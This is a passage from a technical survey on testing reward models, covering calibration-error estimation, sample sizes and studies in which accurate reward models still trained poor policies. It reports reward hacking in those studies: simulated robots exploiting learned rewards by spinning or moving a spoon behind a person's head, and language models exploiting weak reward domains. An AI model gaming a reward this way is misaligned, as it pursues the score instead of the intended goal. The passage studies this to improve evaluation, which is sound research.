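*RewardUQ* also tests uncertainty bounds. Each of its models gives a range for every score, for instance based on the spread among 20 small output networks trained on top of one language model. If output A scores 2.3 ± 0.3 and output B scores 1.2 ± 0.3, the gap could be between 0.5 and 1.7, so the probability that A wins is between 62% and 85%. The expected bound calibration error is computed by grouping the upper bounds into bins and averaging the amount by which the observed win rate exceeds them, counting zero where it doesn't. On a symmetrised set, the lower bounds give the same error.

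This error was below 0.01 for two representative model sizes and below 0.04 in most other cases. But a model can always get zero error by giving bounds of 0% and 100%, so the bound error is informative only alongside a measure of how narrow the ranges are. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often a model is confidently right and confidently wrong, where "confident" means that the two outputs' ranges don't overlap.

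*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a more striking improvement on RewardBench, from an ECE of 26.7% for a baseline to 10.6% for its basic method and 5.2% for its full one. The method asks a language model to rate a single response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities of the nine digits as a distribution over scores. The ECE measures calibration on whether a response is bad, normal or good, not on which of two responses is preferred. The full method also trains on labels for those three levels. The baseline appears to be a general language model without reward training, and accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, so the drop in ECE can't be attributed to better confidence estimates alone.

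The method's formula for preferences is itself miscalibrated because it leaves out ties, counting only the probability that A's rating is strictly higher than B's. It would give two responses with identical, evenly spread rating distributions a 44% chance each of winning, instead of 50%. Adding half of the tie probability to each response's chance would fix this.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, studied reward models from the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for the four responses to a question into probabilities that each response is the best, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the four results. Models with lower expected calibration error tended to be more accurate, though the two rankings didn't match perfectly. The link was strongest for the safety and focus categories and weakest for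 maths and precise instruction following.

Some of that link may be automatic. If a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, so a more accurate model will have a lower ECE even if its confidence is no better a guide to which answers are correct. Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated about the best response in a set without being calibrated about pairs, and vice versa. Their leaderboard results therefore can't show whether the same models give reliable pairwise probabilities.

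*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested calibration on simulated preferences. Its method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models and updates it after every label. On one simulated walking task with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE of five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind a group of separately trained networks.

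This is weak evidence for a general advantage in calibration because it comes from one task and only a few runs. It is also unclear which probability the test used, since the main text describes labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula, but according to an appendix the trajectory with the higher total reward always wins. The appendix also appears to describe calibration data in which every label is 1. Unless the researchers symmetrised those data, the ECE ranking could favour overconfident models, and the Brier scores would be the safer guide.

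### When calibration matters

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Park and colleagues note that changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the choice, so models A and B would always pick the same answer.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. A team can compensate by adjusting the penalty, but no single adjustment works if the scores are stretched on some prompts and compressed on others.

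Calibration matters directly when decisions depend on the model's probabilities. Suppose a team accepts a reward model's choice only when its confidence is above 95% and sends all other comparisons to a person. With model B, the team would accept the ten clear comparisons expecting an error rate of about 1%, but the actual rate would be 10%. With model A, it would correctly send all 20 comparisons to a person.

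Park and colleagues use calibrated probabilities to decide how many solutions to generate for a maths problem. The same arithmetic gives the number of comparisons needed to see one rare error. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the language model needs five attempts if each has a 50% chance of success, and 14 if each has a 20% chance. If a reward model predicts 50% when the truth is 20%, the language model would stop after five attempts, with only a 67% chance of at least one success. Park and colleagues found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success in this way, especially on hard problems unlike their training data.

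Uncertainty-penalised training lowers an output's reward when the reward model's score for it is uncertain, which gives the policy less incentive to produce such outputs. If the uncertainty estimates are too small, the penalty has little effect. The estimates can also be too large if the networks in an ensemble agree about every preference but their scores differ by a constant. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

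Researchers also use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label for further training. If they choose the 100 comparisons with predictions closest to 50%, temperature scaling doesn't change the selection, because it preserves the order of the predictions' distances from 50%. But a prediction near 50% can mean that judges are evenly split or that the model hasn't learned what they prefer, and a new label is much more useful in the second case. Zhou and Biyik distinguish these cases by drawing several reward models from their distribution and computing the expected information gain from a label. If two equally plausible models both predict 50%, a label can't show which is right, and the gain is zero. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits. Expected information gain was the only one of the three selection rules they tried that did at least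 as well as random selection with all five methods.

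## How many comparisons a calibration test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model almost never has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on a real test set, because chance makes the observed win rates differ from the predicted ones. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps across bins and ignores their direction, so a rate that is too high in one bin can't cancel a rate that is too low in another.

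### The ECE of a perfect model

Suppose a researcher sorts n comparisons into B bins of equal size, so that each bin holds n/B. Let p be the typical predicted probability that the higher-scoring output wins, and let q be 1 − p. If the model is calibrated, the gap in each bin averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(pqB/n). The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. This gives

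$$\text{expected ECE of a calibrated model} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{pqB}{n}}$$

With ten bins, 500 comparisons and predictions near 75%, the standard deviation in each bin is 6.1 percentage points and the expected ECE is 4.9%. With 5,000 comparisons, the expected ECE falls to 1.5%.

| Comparisons | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
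| 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

Measured ECE also varies around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for ten bins and 500 comparisons. Two perfectly calibrated models tested on separate sets of that size will therefore differ by more than three points about one time in 20. A reported improvement from 6% to 4% could easily be due to chance.

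The expected ECE also depends on how confident a model is. A calibrated model with predictions near 95% would average an ECE of 2.5% on the same 500 comparisons, half that of a calibrated model with predictions near 75%. A researcher who ranks the two by ECE will usually prefer the first, even though both are equally well calibrated.

Miscalibration raises the measured ECE by less than the true ECE. If a model predicts about a 75% chance of winning in every comparison but the outputs win only 70% of the time, its true ECE is 5%. Its measured ECE on 500 comparisons would average 6.6%, less than two percentage points above the calibrated model's.

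The bias can change which method a researcher chooses. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers to find the best one. Using standard ECE led to the same choice as the paper's reference calculation for three classifiers, and using a less biased measure did so for seven. For four classifiers, only the less biased measure matched the reference, and the reverse never happened, but McNemar's exact test needs at least six such differences to reach significance.

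### Number and placement of bins

Using fewer bins reduces the upward bias but hides more of the real error. If a model is overconfident in one half of a bin and underconfident in the other half, the two errors cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can only lower a model's true calibration error, and construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49 points. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 images. With 15 bins its calibration error appeared to be about 2%, and with finer bins it was at least twice that. (An uncorrected estimate also rises with the number of bins when nothing is hidden, so a researcher should remove the bias before reading such an increase as real error.)

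Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. On all three of their image datasets, bins that held equal numbers of items had less bias than bins of equal width. Their measure squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values, so each bin adds pq/n to the expected total however few items it holds. The classifiers were nearly always very confident, which left many of the equal-width bins almost empty.

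ECE itself gives a nearly empty bin little weight, so this argument applies less to it. Equal-width bins cause a different problem when most of a reward model's predictions are close to 50%, because one or two bins then hold most of the comparisons and errors within them can cancel.

### Subtracting the bias

For squared gaps the bias has a simple correction, which meteorologists worked out in 2012. In bin m, let s be the average prediction, ŷ the observed rate and n_m the number of comparisons. The corrected estimate is

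$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(s_m-\hat y_m)^2 - \frac{\hat y_m(1-\hat y_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose a bin of 50 comparisons has an average prediction of 75% and an observed rate of 68%. The squared gap is 0.0049 and the subtracted term is 0.68 × 0.32/49 = 0.0044, so chance could account for nearly all of the seven-point gap.

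The total can come out slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Researchers averaging several estimates should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected formula also needs less data. To estimate the squared error to within 50%, the uncorrected formula needs a sample size roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs a sample size proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore quadruples the sample needed for the uncorrected formula but only doubles it for the corrected one.

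ECE has no such formula, because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues instead estimate its bias by simulation. They draw a new rate for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed rate, recompute ECE, and repeat this many times. They take the average increase over the measured ECE as the bias and subtract it from the measured ECE. They call this method a heuristic. On two image datasets, it brought estimates much closer to the true value.

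The bias correction subtracts too little when a model is perfectly calibrated. The simulation starts from the observed gaps, which already include chance error, and adds the same amount of chance error again. This makes the average gap √2 times as large rather than twice as large, so the method subtracts only about 41% of the bias. An expected ECE of 4.9% falls to 2.9% instead of zero.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest another estimator, which starts with two equally filled bins and adds more as long as the observed rate rises from each bin to the next. It had the least bias for realistic, somewhat miscalibrated classifiers, but the corrected squared estimate did better for perfectly calibrated ones.

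### Why the bootstrap misleads near zero

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the comparisons together with their labels, has the same problem as the heuristic. For the calibrated model with 500 comparisons and ten bins, measured ECE averages 4.9% and the bootstrap values average about 6.9%. A typical 95% interval would run from roughly 4% to 10%, although the true ECE is zero.

A confidence interval built from resampled ECE values almost never includes zero, because ECE can't be negative and at least one bin will show a gap between predicted and observed rates. A researcher who treats an interval above zero as proof of miscalibration will therefore reject almost every model, including well-calibrated ones.

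### Simulating a calibrated model

The researcher can instead find out what ECE the same predictions would produce if they were correct. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, sets this out as an algorithm that works with any measure of calibration. For a reward model, the steps are:

1. Compute ECE from the real labels.
2. Keep all the predictions and bins, and discard the labels.
3. Draw a new label for each comparison, using the model's predicted probability. If the model gives output A a 75% chance, A wins with probability 75%.
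4. Compute ECE from the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. The p-value is the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the real one.

In the example with 500 comparisons, the simulated values would average 4.9%, and 5% of them would exceed 6.9%. A measured ECE of 6% would have a p-value of about 0.17, so it would not be evidence of miscalibration.

The simulated labels follow exactly the distribution under the null hypothesis, so the test has the right false alarm rate if the comparisons are independent. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) describes earlier experiments with ten classes in which a related method, consistency resampling, rejected calibrated models too often. This may be because consistency resampling usually resamples the predictions as well as the labels.

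*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains how the same simulations can put a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram. For a bin with 50 comparisons and an average prediction of 75%, the 95% band runs from about 63% to 87%. A calibrated model has a 5% chance of falling outside the band in each bin, so with ten bins it has about a 40% chance of falling outside at least once.

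### The slope test

ECE tests need many comparisons because they are designed to detect errors of every shape. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even with their best estimator, they needed more than 10,000 items to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. But the errors in each simulated model were all in the same direction, so comparing the average prediction with the overall rate would detect the same 2% error with 80% power in about 3,900 items.

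The most likely error in a reward model is a wrong scale, with all score gaps too large or too small. The slope test looks for this directly. It fits a logistic regression of the labels on the score gaps:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(b\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

A calibrated model has a slope b of 1, and an overconfident one has a slope below 1. The fitted slope is 1/T, where T is the temperature that minimises log loss on the same data. Statistics programs usually add an intercept, which corresponds to the offset in Platt scaling, but for comparisons it should be zero. If the researcher randomises the order within each pair and the intercept still differs from zero, the labeller probably favours one position.

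Each comparison contributes g²p(1 − p) to the precision of the slope, where g is its score gap. The number needed to detect a slope b is then

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(1-b)^2 \times \text{average of } g^2p(1-p)}$$

For predictions of 75%, g is ln 3 = 1.10 and the contribution is 1.207 × 0.1875 = 0.226. Detecting a true slope of 0.8 with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power takes 7.85/(0.04 × 0.226), or about 870 comparisons. At that slope, outputs predicted to win 75% of the time win 70.7% of the time. The usual formula for distinguishing 70.7% from 75% gives 805 comparisons, so the approximation errs slightly high. With 870 comparisons, a ten-bin ECE test would detect the same error only about half the time.

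Close comparisons provide little information about the slope, because changing the scale hardly moves a prediction near 50%. The same test takes about 5,000 comparisons at a predicted probability of 60% and about 450 at 90%. A researcher can compute the average of g²p(1 − p) before collecting any labels, since it depends only on the scores.

Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, needs no regression. It checks whether the Brier score is as low as the model's own probabilities imply it should be:

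$$z = \frac{\sum\big[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big]}{\sqrt{\sum(1-2p)^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Model B predicted ten comparisons with 69.2% confidence and got six right, and another ten with 98.8% confidence and got nine right. If its probabilities were right, its Brier score would average 0.113. The actual score is 0.173, which gives z = 1.85, just short of significance. With 40 comparisons in the same proportions, z would be 2.61.

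### Errors that the slope test misses

A model can be miscalibrated and still have a slope of exactly 1. Suppose half of its predictions give an output a 70% chance of winning, and those outputs win 75% of the time. The other half give an output a 90% chance, and those outputs win 88.1% of the time. The model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in the regression. Its true ECE is 3.5%. Temperature scaling tends to leave such errors in place. If the researcher chooses T to minimise log loss, the slope on the data used to choose T is 1 by construction, so testing the slope on those data is pointless.

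*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for calibration errors of unknown shape. The test computes a bias-corrected squared calibration error with 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on, and rejects calibration if any result is too large. Coarse bins detect broad errors, and fine bins detect errors that change direction often. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the test divides the significance level by the number of binnings.

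In a simulation with 10,000 items and an error that switched repeatedly between overconfidence and underconfidence, a simpler version of the test detected the problem far more often than a slope test or an ECE test with a fixed number of bins. It used a single number of bins, calculated from the sample size and the smoothness of the simulated error. That smoothness is usually unknown for real data. Lee and colleagues applied the test with several binnings to image classifiers. On the same 8,000 images, it rejected one recalibrated version of a classifier with an ECE of 1.69% but not another with an ECE of 1.76%. The paper's own example is a rejection at 1.57% and an acceptance at 1.84%, but those two versions went through different tests. As the paper describes these experiments, each binning had its own 5% threshold, rather than the 5% being divided among the binnings. That would put the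 overall false alarm rate above 5%, so the individual rejections are weaker evidence than they seem.

For the slope test, halving the smallest detectable error takes four times as many comparisons. For errors of unknown shape, it takes about 5.7 times as many, even assuming a fixed limit on how fast the error can change as the prediction changes. Lee and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no test can reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, however large the sample, because the error could alternate too quickly for any data to show it. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating ECE.

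Neither the slope test nor T-Cal detects an error that depends on something other than the prediction. The reward model with the planted length bias can pass both, because its errors on longer and shorter outputs average out. A researcher who suspects length can check the comparisons in which the model gives the longer output a 75% chance of winning. That output wins only 61% of the time, and telling the two rates apart takes about 80 such comparisons. Adding the difference in length to the logistic regression as a second variable tests for the same bias across all predictions.

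### When the true probability is known

When a simulated labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the researcher knows the probability w that each output wins. Subtracting w from the reward model's prediction gives the error on each comparison without label noise. If the reward model has learned the true probabilities exactly, every error is zero, and so is the model's ECE.

To test calibration, the researcher should average w within each bin before measuring the gap. Averaging the individual distances |p − w| tests a stricter condition than calibration.

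Suppose the reward model predicts 75% and the true probabilities average 70.7%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between comparisons. Detecting the difference takes about 42 comparisons using the true probabilities, compared with 805 using sampled labels. Using the true probabilities also reduces the upward bias of ECE. For a calibrated model with the same spread, 500 comparisons in ten bins give an expected ECE of 1.1% instead of 4.9%.

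With an oracle labeller, w is always 0 or 1, so using w is the same as using the label. The researcher therefore needs as many comparisons as with any other labels.

### Comparing two models

To find out which of two reward models has the better probabilities, the researcher should score both on the same comparisons and avoid ECE. The Brier score and log loss are plain averages over comparisons, so they have no bias from binning and allow a paired test. For each comparison, the researcher subtracts one model's loss from the other's. The average difference divided by its standard error gives z, and the sample size is

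$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference in loss})}{(\text{average difference in loss})^2}$$

Model B gives scores twice as large as those of the calibrated model A. If the true win rates are exactly the 60% and 90% that A predicts, the Brier score averages 0.165 for A and 0.173 for B. The difference of 0.008 has a standard deviation of 0.074 across comparisons, so detecting it with 80% power takes about 650 shared comparisons. With separate test sets, each model would need about 12,600. Sharing comparisons helps this much because both models do badly whenever the less likely option wins.

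Log loss needs only about 355 shared comparisons here because it penalizes B heavily when an output with a predicted 98.8% chance of winning loses. Most of the evidence comes from a few large penalties, so the normal approximation is rough. A researcher who plans to use log loss should check the power by simulation.

A and B rank all outputs identically, so the difference in their losses comes entirely from calibration. Most pairs of models also differ in how well their predictions separate likely winners from unlikely ones. Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for this separation. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower loss despite worse calibration.

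To separate the two, a researcher can fit a temperature for each model on other data and record how much the correction lowers the model's loss on each test comparison. A model that was already on the right scale gains almost nothing. The researcher then runs the paired test on the difference between the two models' gains. This test compares only the errors that a temperature can correct, so it misses the same errors as the slope test.

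## Failures that held-out comparisons do not show

Accuracy and calibration tests can detect only errors that occur in the test comparisons. In the planted failure, the reward model overvalued length everywhere, and an accuracy test needed about 225 comparisons to detect it. Suppose instead that the bias affects only a share e of the comparisons, such as those about computer code, and that the model is healthy on the rest. If accuracy falls by Δ on the affected comparisons, it falls by only eΔ overall, and the sample-size formula becomes

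$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0q_0} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1q_1}}{e\,\Delta}\right)^2, \qquad p_1 = p_0 - e\,\Delta$$

The numerator hardly changes with e, so the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to 1/e².

| Share of comparisons affected | Overall drop in accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.1 points | 225 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 855 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 3,330 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 20,500 |
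| 5% | 0.3 | 81,500 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 2 million |

A researcher who knows which comparisons are affected needs far fewer of them. If the affected share, e, is 10%, a random sample of 2,250 contains the 225 relevant comparisons. A paired test against a healthy model would take about 1,300 shared comparisons, provided the two models agree on everything else. As e shrinks, both numbers grow only in proportion to 1/e.

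Neither approach helps if the share is zero. The model then has the same accuracy as one without the flaw, so a test at the 5% level rejects it 5% of the time, whether the test uses 100 comparisons or a million. Power can fall below 5% if the feature the model wrongly relies on correlates with quality in the test data, because the flaw then raises the model's accuracy.

The share can realistically be zero, because test outputs usually come from the same source as the training data, while a policy that optimises the reward model may produce outputs that never came from that source.

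### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

Tien and colleagues built three simulated robot tasks in which this happens. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on the person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They paired 324 of these trajectories in every possible way, which gave 52,326 training comparisons, and used the true reward to label them without error. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

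They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

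In all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher learned reward than the good one (last column). The reinforcement learning therefore worked, and the reward model caused the failure. If the reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour, the bad policy would have had the lower learned reward.

Sampling error can't explain the result either. The 1,770 test comparisons reuse 60 trajectories, so the uncertainty in Reacher's accuracy is larger than the 0.8 points given by a formula that assumes independent comparisons. But more comparisons of the same kind would only have measured the same high accuracy more precisely.

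Watching the trained policy would have revealed the problem within a few attempts, although training the policy takes most of the resources in such a test. A Reacher policy with the expert's 82.7% success rate would have a 1.8% chance of succeeding at most once in four attempts. For a policy with a 10% success rate, that chance would be 95%. Four attempts are also enough to detect the failures in the other two tasks with more than 80% power, if the expert's success rate is known.

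The errors were small in the training data but large in the trained policies. In the Reacher data, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then learned to fold its arm and spin much faster than in any training trajectory, so even the small weight produced a high score. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth equals the absolute distance. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the person's head.

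### What more data and better fit changed

Collecting more training comparisons helped in the feeding task. Going from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6% and the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the scratching task, success never exceeded 1.3%.

Mistakes in the training labels made the policies worse without lowering accuracy much. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. In one experiment with Bradley-Terry labels, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

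Tien and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent for training purposes. Its value depends on which situations the researcher includes. On situations from the training data, the distance from the true reward was 0.210 for a larger neural network and 0.233 for a smaller one. On situations that arose during reinforcement learning, it was 0.707 for the larger network and 0.598 for the smaller one, so a researcher with access only to the first set would have chosen the wrong network.

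Two attempted repairs also failed. One added a penalty for straying from the training data, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty and its behaviour got worse. The other added comparisons over 50 rounds. In each round, the researchers sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and updated the reward model. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

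HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception, because the learned reward scored the bad policy clearly higher than the expert only with the smallest dataset. With the largest, it correctly scored the expert much higher (816 against 191), but the policy trained on it still did badly. That failure came from the reinforcement learning, not the reward model. Tien and colleagues attribute the exception to HalfCheetah's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. A poor policy therefore doesn't establish reward misidentification by itself, and researchers also need to check which policy the learned reward scores higher.

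These are small networks on simulated tasks, with three seeds each, so the results don't show how often accurate reward models fail in general.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

In many systems the policy and the reward model learn together, with a judge comparing the policy's latest trajectories in each round. If the policy ends up behaving well, the reward model seems to work. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* checks this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. The paper calls the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner.

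In HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how much training the sampler received while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They ran the whole procedure ten times per setting and trained five relearners on each reward model. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners, probably because it changed which clips were compared. With eight million training steps, most of the clips already showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the poor and middling behaviour that a new policy has to pass through. With one million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good running.

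Held-out comparisons from the same sampler would have the same gap. They would mostly test whether the reward model can rank good running against better running, not how it scores a policy that is just starting to learn. This may also be why Tien and colleagues had less trouble with HalfCheetah, since adding random actions gave them trajectories ranging from expert to aimless.

The 50 relearners per setting share ten reward models, so they are not 50 independent tests of the reward-learning method. The effect was absent in the paper's simpler tasks, where the world has a small number of positions.

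In one of those simpler tasks, a sampler's success revealed little about how well relearners would do. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The sampler rarely visited the outer room, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and a single reward model sometimes gave a high score to an arbitrary spot in that room. Some relearners went there and earned almost nothing, although others did better than their samplers. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the mistaken scores were lower, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one reward model as with five.

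The random seed can affect whether a reward model fails in this way. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. On trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal. In another, the goal is usually in the same place during training but can be anywhere in the final test.

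With the standard method, the average return on one of the water tasks was 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the results depended mainly on how many of the five seeds learned the false goal. If 20% of runs learn the false goal, there is a 33% chance that none of the five will, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

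The tasks with a usual goal position also illustrate dilution, because the misleading pattern holds in 90% of training environments. If each held-out comparison came from one of these training environments, a reward model that had learned only the usual position could be right in the 90% where the pattern holds and guess in the other 10%, for an accuracy of 95%.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

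Accuracy measures how often the reward model is wrong but not which answers it is wrong about, and optimisation selects for some mistakes far more than others. A short calculation shows this for best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest.

Reward model A makes small random errors on every answer, and both the true rewards and the errors are normally distributed. An accuracy of 98% then means a correlation of 0.998 between true and learned rewards, by the arcsine formula. Under these assumptions, the answer that A picks has on average 99.8% of the best possible gain in true reward, for any n.

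Reward model B ranks answers perfectly except for the 1% that contain a defect, such as an endlessly repeated phrase. These answers are the worst of all, but B gives them the highest scores. B is wrong when exactly one of the two answers in a comparison has the defect, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of comparisons, so its accuracy is also 98%. But among 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the defect, in which case B will pick a defective one.

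If only 0.1% of answers had the defect, B's accuracy would be 99.8%. A test would need about 1,500 random comparisons for a 95% chance of showing at least one mistake, yet B would still pick a defective answer in 63% of best-of-1,000 choices. Reinforcement learning can make defective answers even more frequent, because it changes the policy to produce more of whatever scores well.

The same reasoning gives a general limit on what a low error rate can promise. If the overall error rate is ε, the error rate on a kind of comparison that makes up a share e of the test can be as high as ε/e. With 2% errors overall, a reward model could be wrong every time on any kind that makes up 2% of the test or less. A low average error therefore protects against bad behaviour only if the test gives enough weight to every kind of output that a policy might move towards. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper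 by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle puts the conclusion plainly: low training error does not guarantee low regret. (Regret, as before, is the shortfall from the best available behaviour.)

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

These examples show that such failures can happen. How often they happen has to be measured, and in the evidence so far, accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts policy quality moderately well.

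Wen and colleagues measured the link with the ten reward models from their label-flipping experiment. They optimised one language model against each, by best-of-n sampling and separately by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Using each reward model in turn as the true reward gave 90 pairings of a true reward with a learned one. For each pairing they computed the learned model's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved:

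$$\frac{J(\text{policy trained on learned reward}) - J(\text{starting policy})}{J(\text{policy trained on true reward}) - J(\text{starting policy})}$$

J is the average true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The difference makes sense because best-of-n can only choose among outputs that the starting model already produces.

The most accurate reward model often didn't lead to the best policy. The reciprocal of its policy's rank among the nine (1 for first place, ½ for second) averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing a reward model at random would average 0.31, and always choosing the one with the second-best policy would average 0.5.

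The damage from strong optimisation also depended on which model served as the true reward. Stronger best-of-n optimisation hardly ever lowered the true reward when that model had been trained without flipped labels. When it had been trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every learned model.

Accuracy on one kind of prompt poorly predicted policy quality on another. For best-of-n, policy quality on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths comparisons, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code comparisons. For PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and policy quality on maths prompts was only 0.15.

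Calibration predicted less than accuracy did, with correlations for expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. These low correlations were expected, because the scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-n and mattered little in these PPO runs, which had no penalty for leaving the starting policy.

The 90 pairings involve only ten reward models and ten policies for each form of optimisation, so they provide much less information than 90 independent pairings would. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.46 to 0.73 with 90 independent pairings, but from about −0.03 to 0.90 with ten. The ten models also share a starting point and differ mainly in label noise, so their errors are probably more alike than those of reward models from different teams.

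Frick and colleagues tested nine popular, high-scoring reward models by having people judge the language models trained with them. They had each reward model choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on its preferences using DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models, the original Llama model and two other baselines. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about ten points either way. The original was rated 1178. Four of the trained models were rated between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models brought no measurable improvement.

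Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than any other measure in the benchmark. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Even this is too optimistic, because the researchers compared dozens of combinations of measure and category on the same nine ratings, so the highest correlations are partly due to luck.

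A correlation can also depend heavily on a single model. The paper's rounded scores for choosing correct answers over incorrect ones have a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both. The scores also put two models from the same family in the wrong order. InternLM2-20B-Reward chose the correct answer 63% of the time and the 7B version 60%, but the policy trained on the 20B model was rated 1173, clearly below the 1204 for the policy trained on the 7B model.

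Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench. Among models with similar scores, the remaining differences may reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark more than quality. A sample that included weak reward models might well have given a positive correlation.

The benchmark's most useful hint may be that a reward model's worst categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. For accuracy, using scores near the bottom of the range across categories raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. That improvement is far too small to establish with nine models, though the same pattern appeared for nearly every measure. The pattern fits Frick and colleagues' explanation that a language model can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak.

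DPO is also a mild test because every response in its training data came from the original model. The reward models never scored the output of a policy that had already learned from them. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might give different results.

### A more accurate judge and a worse policy

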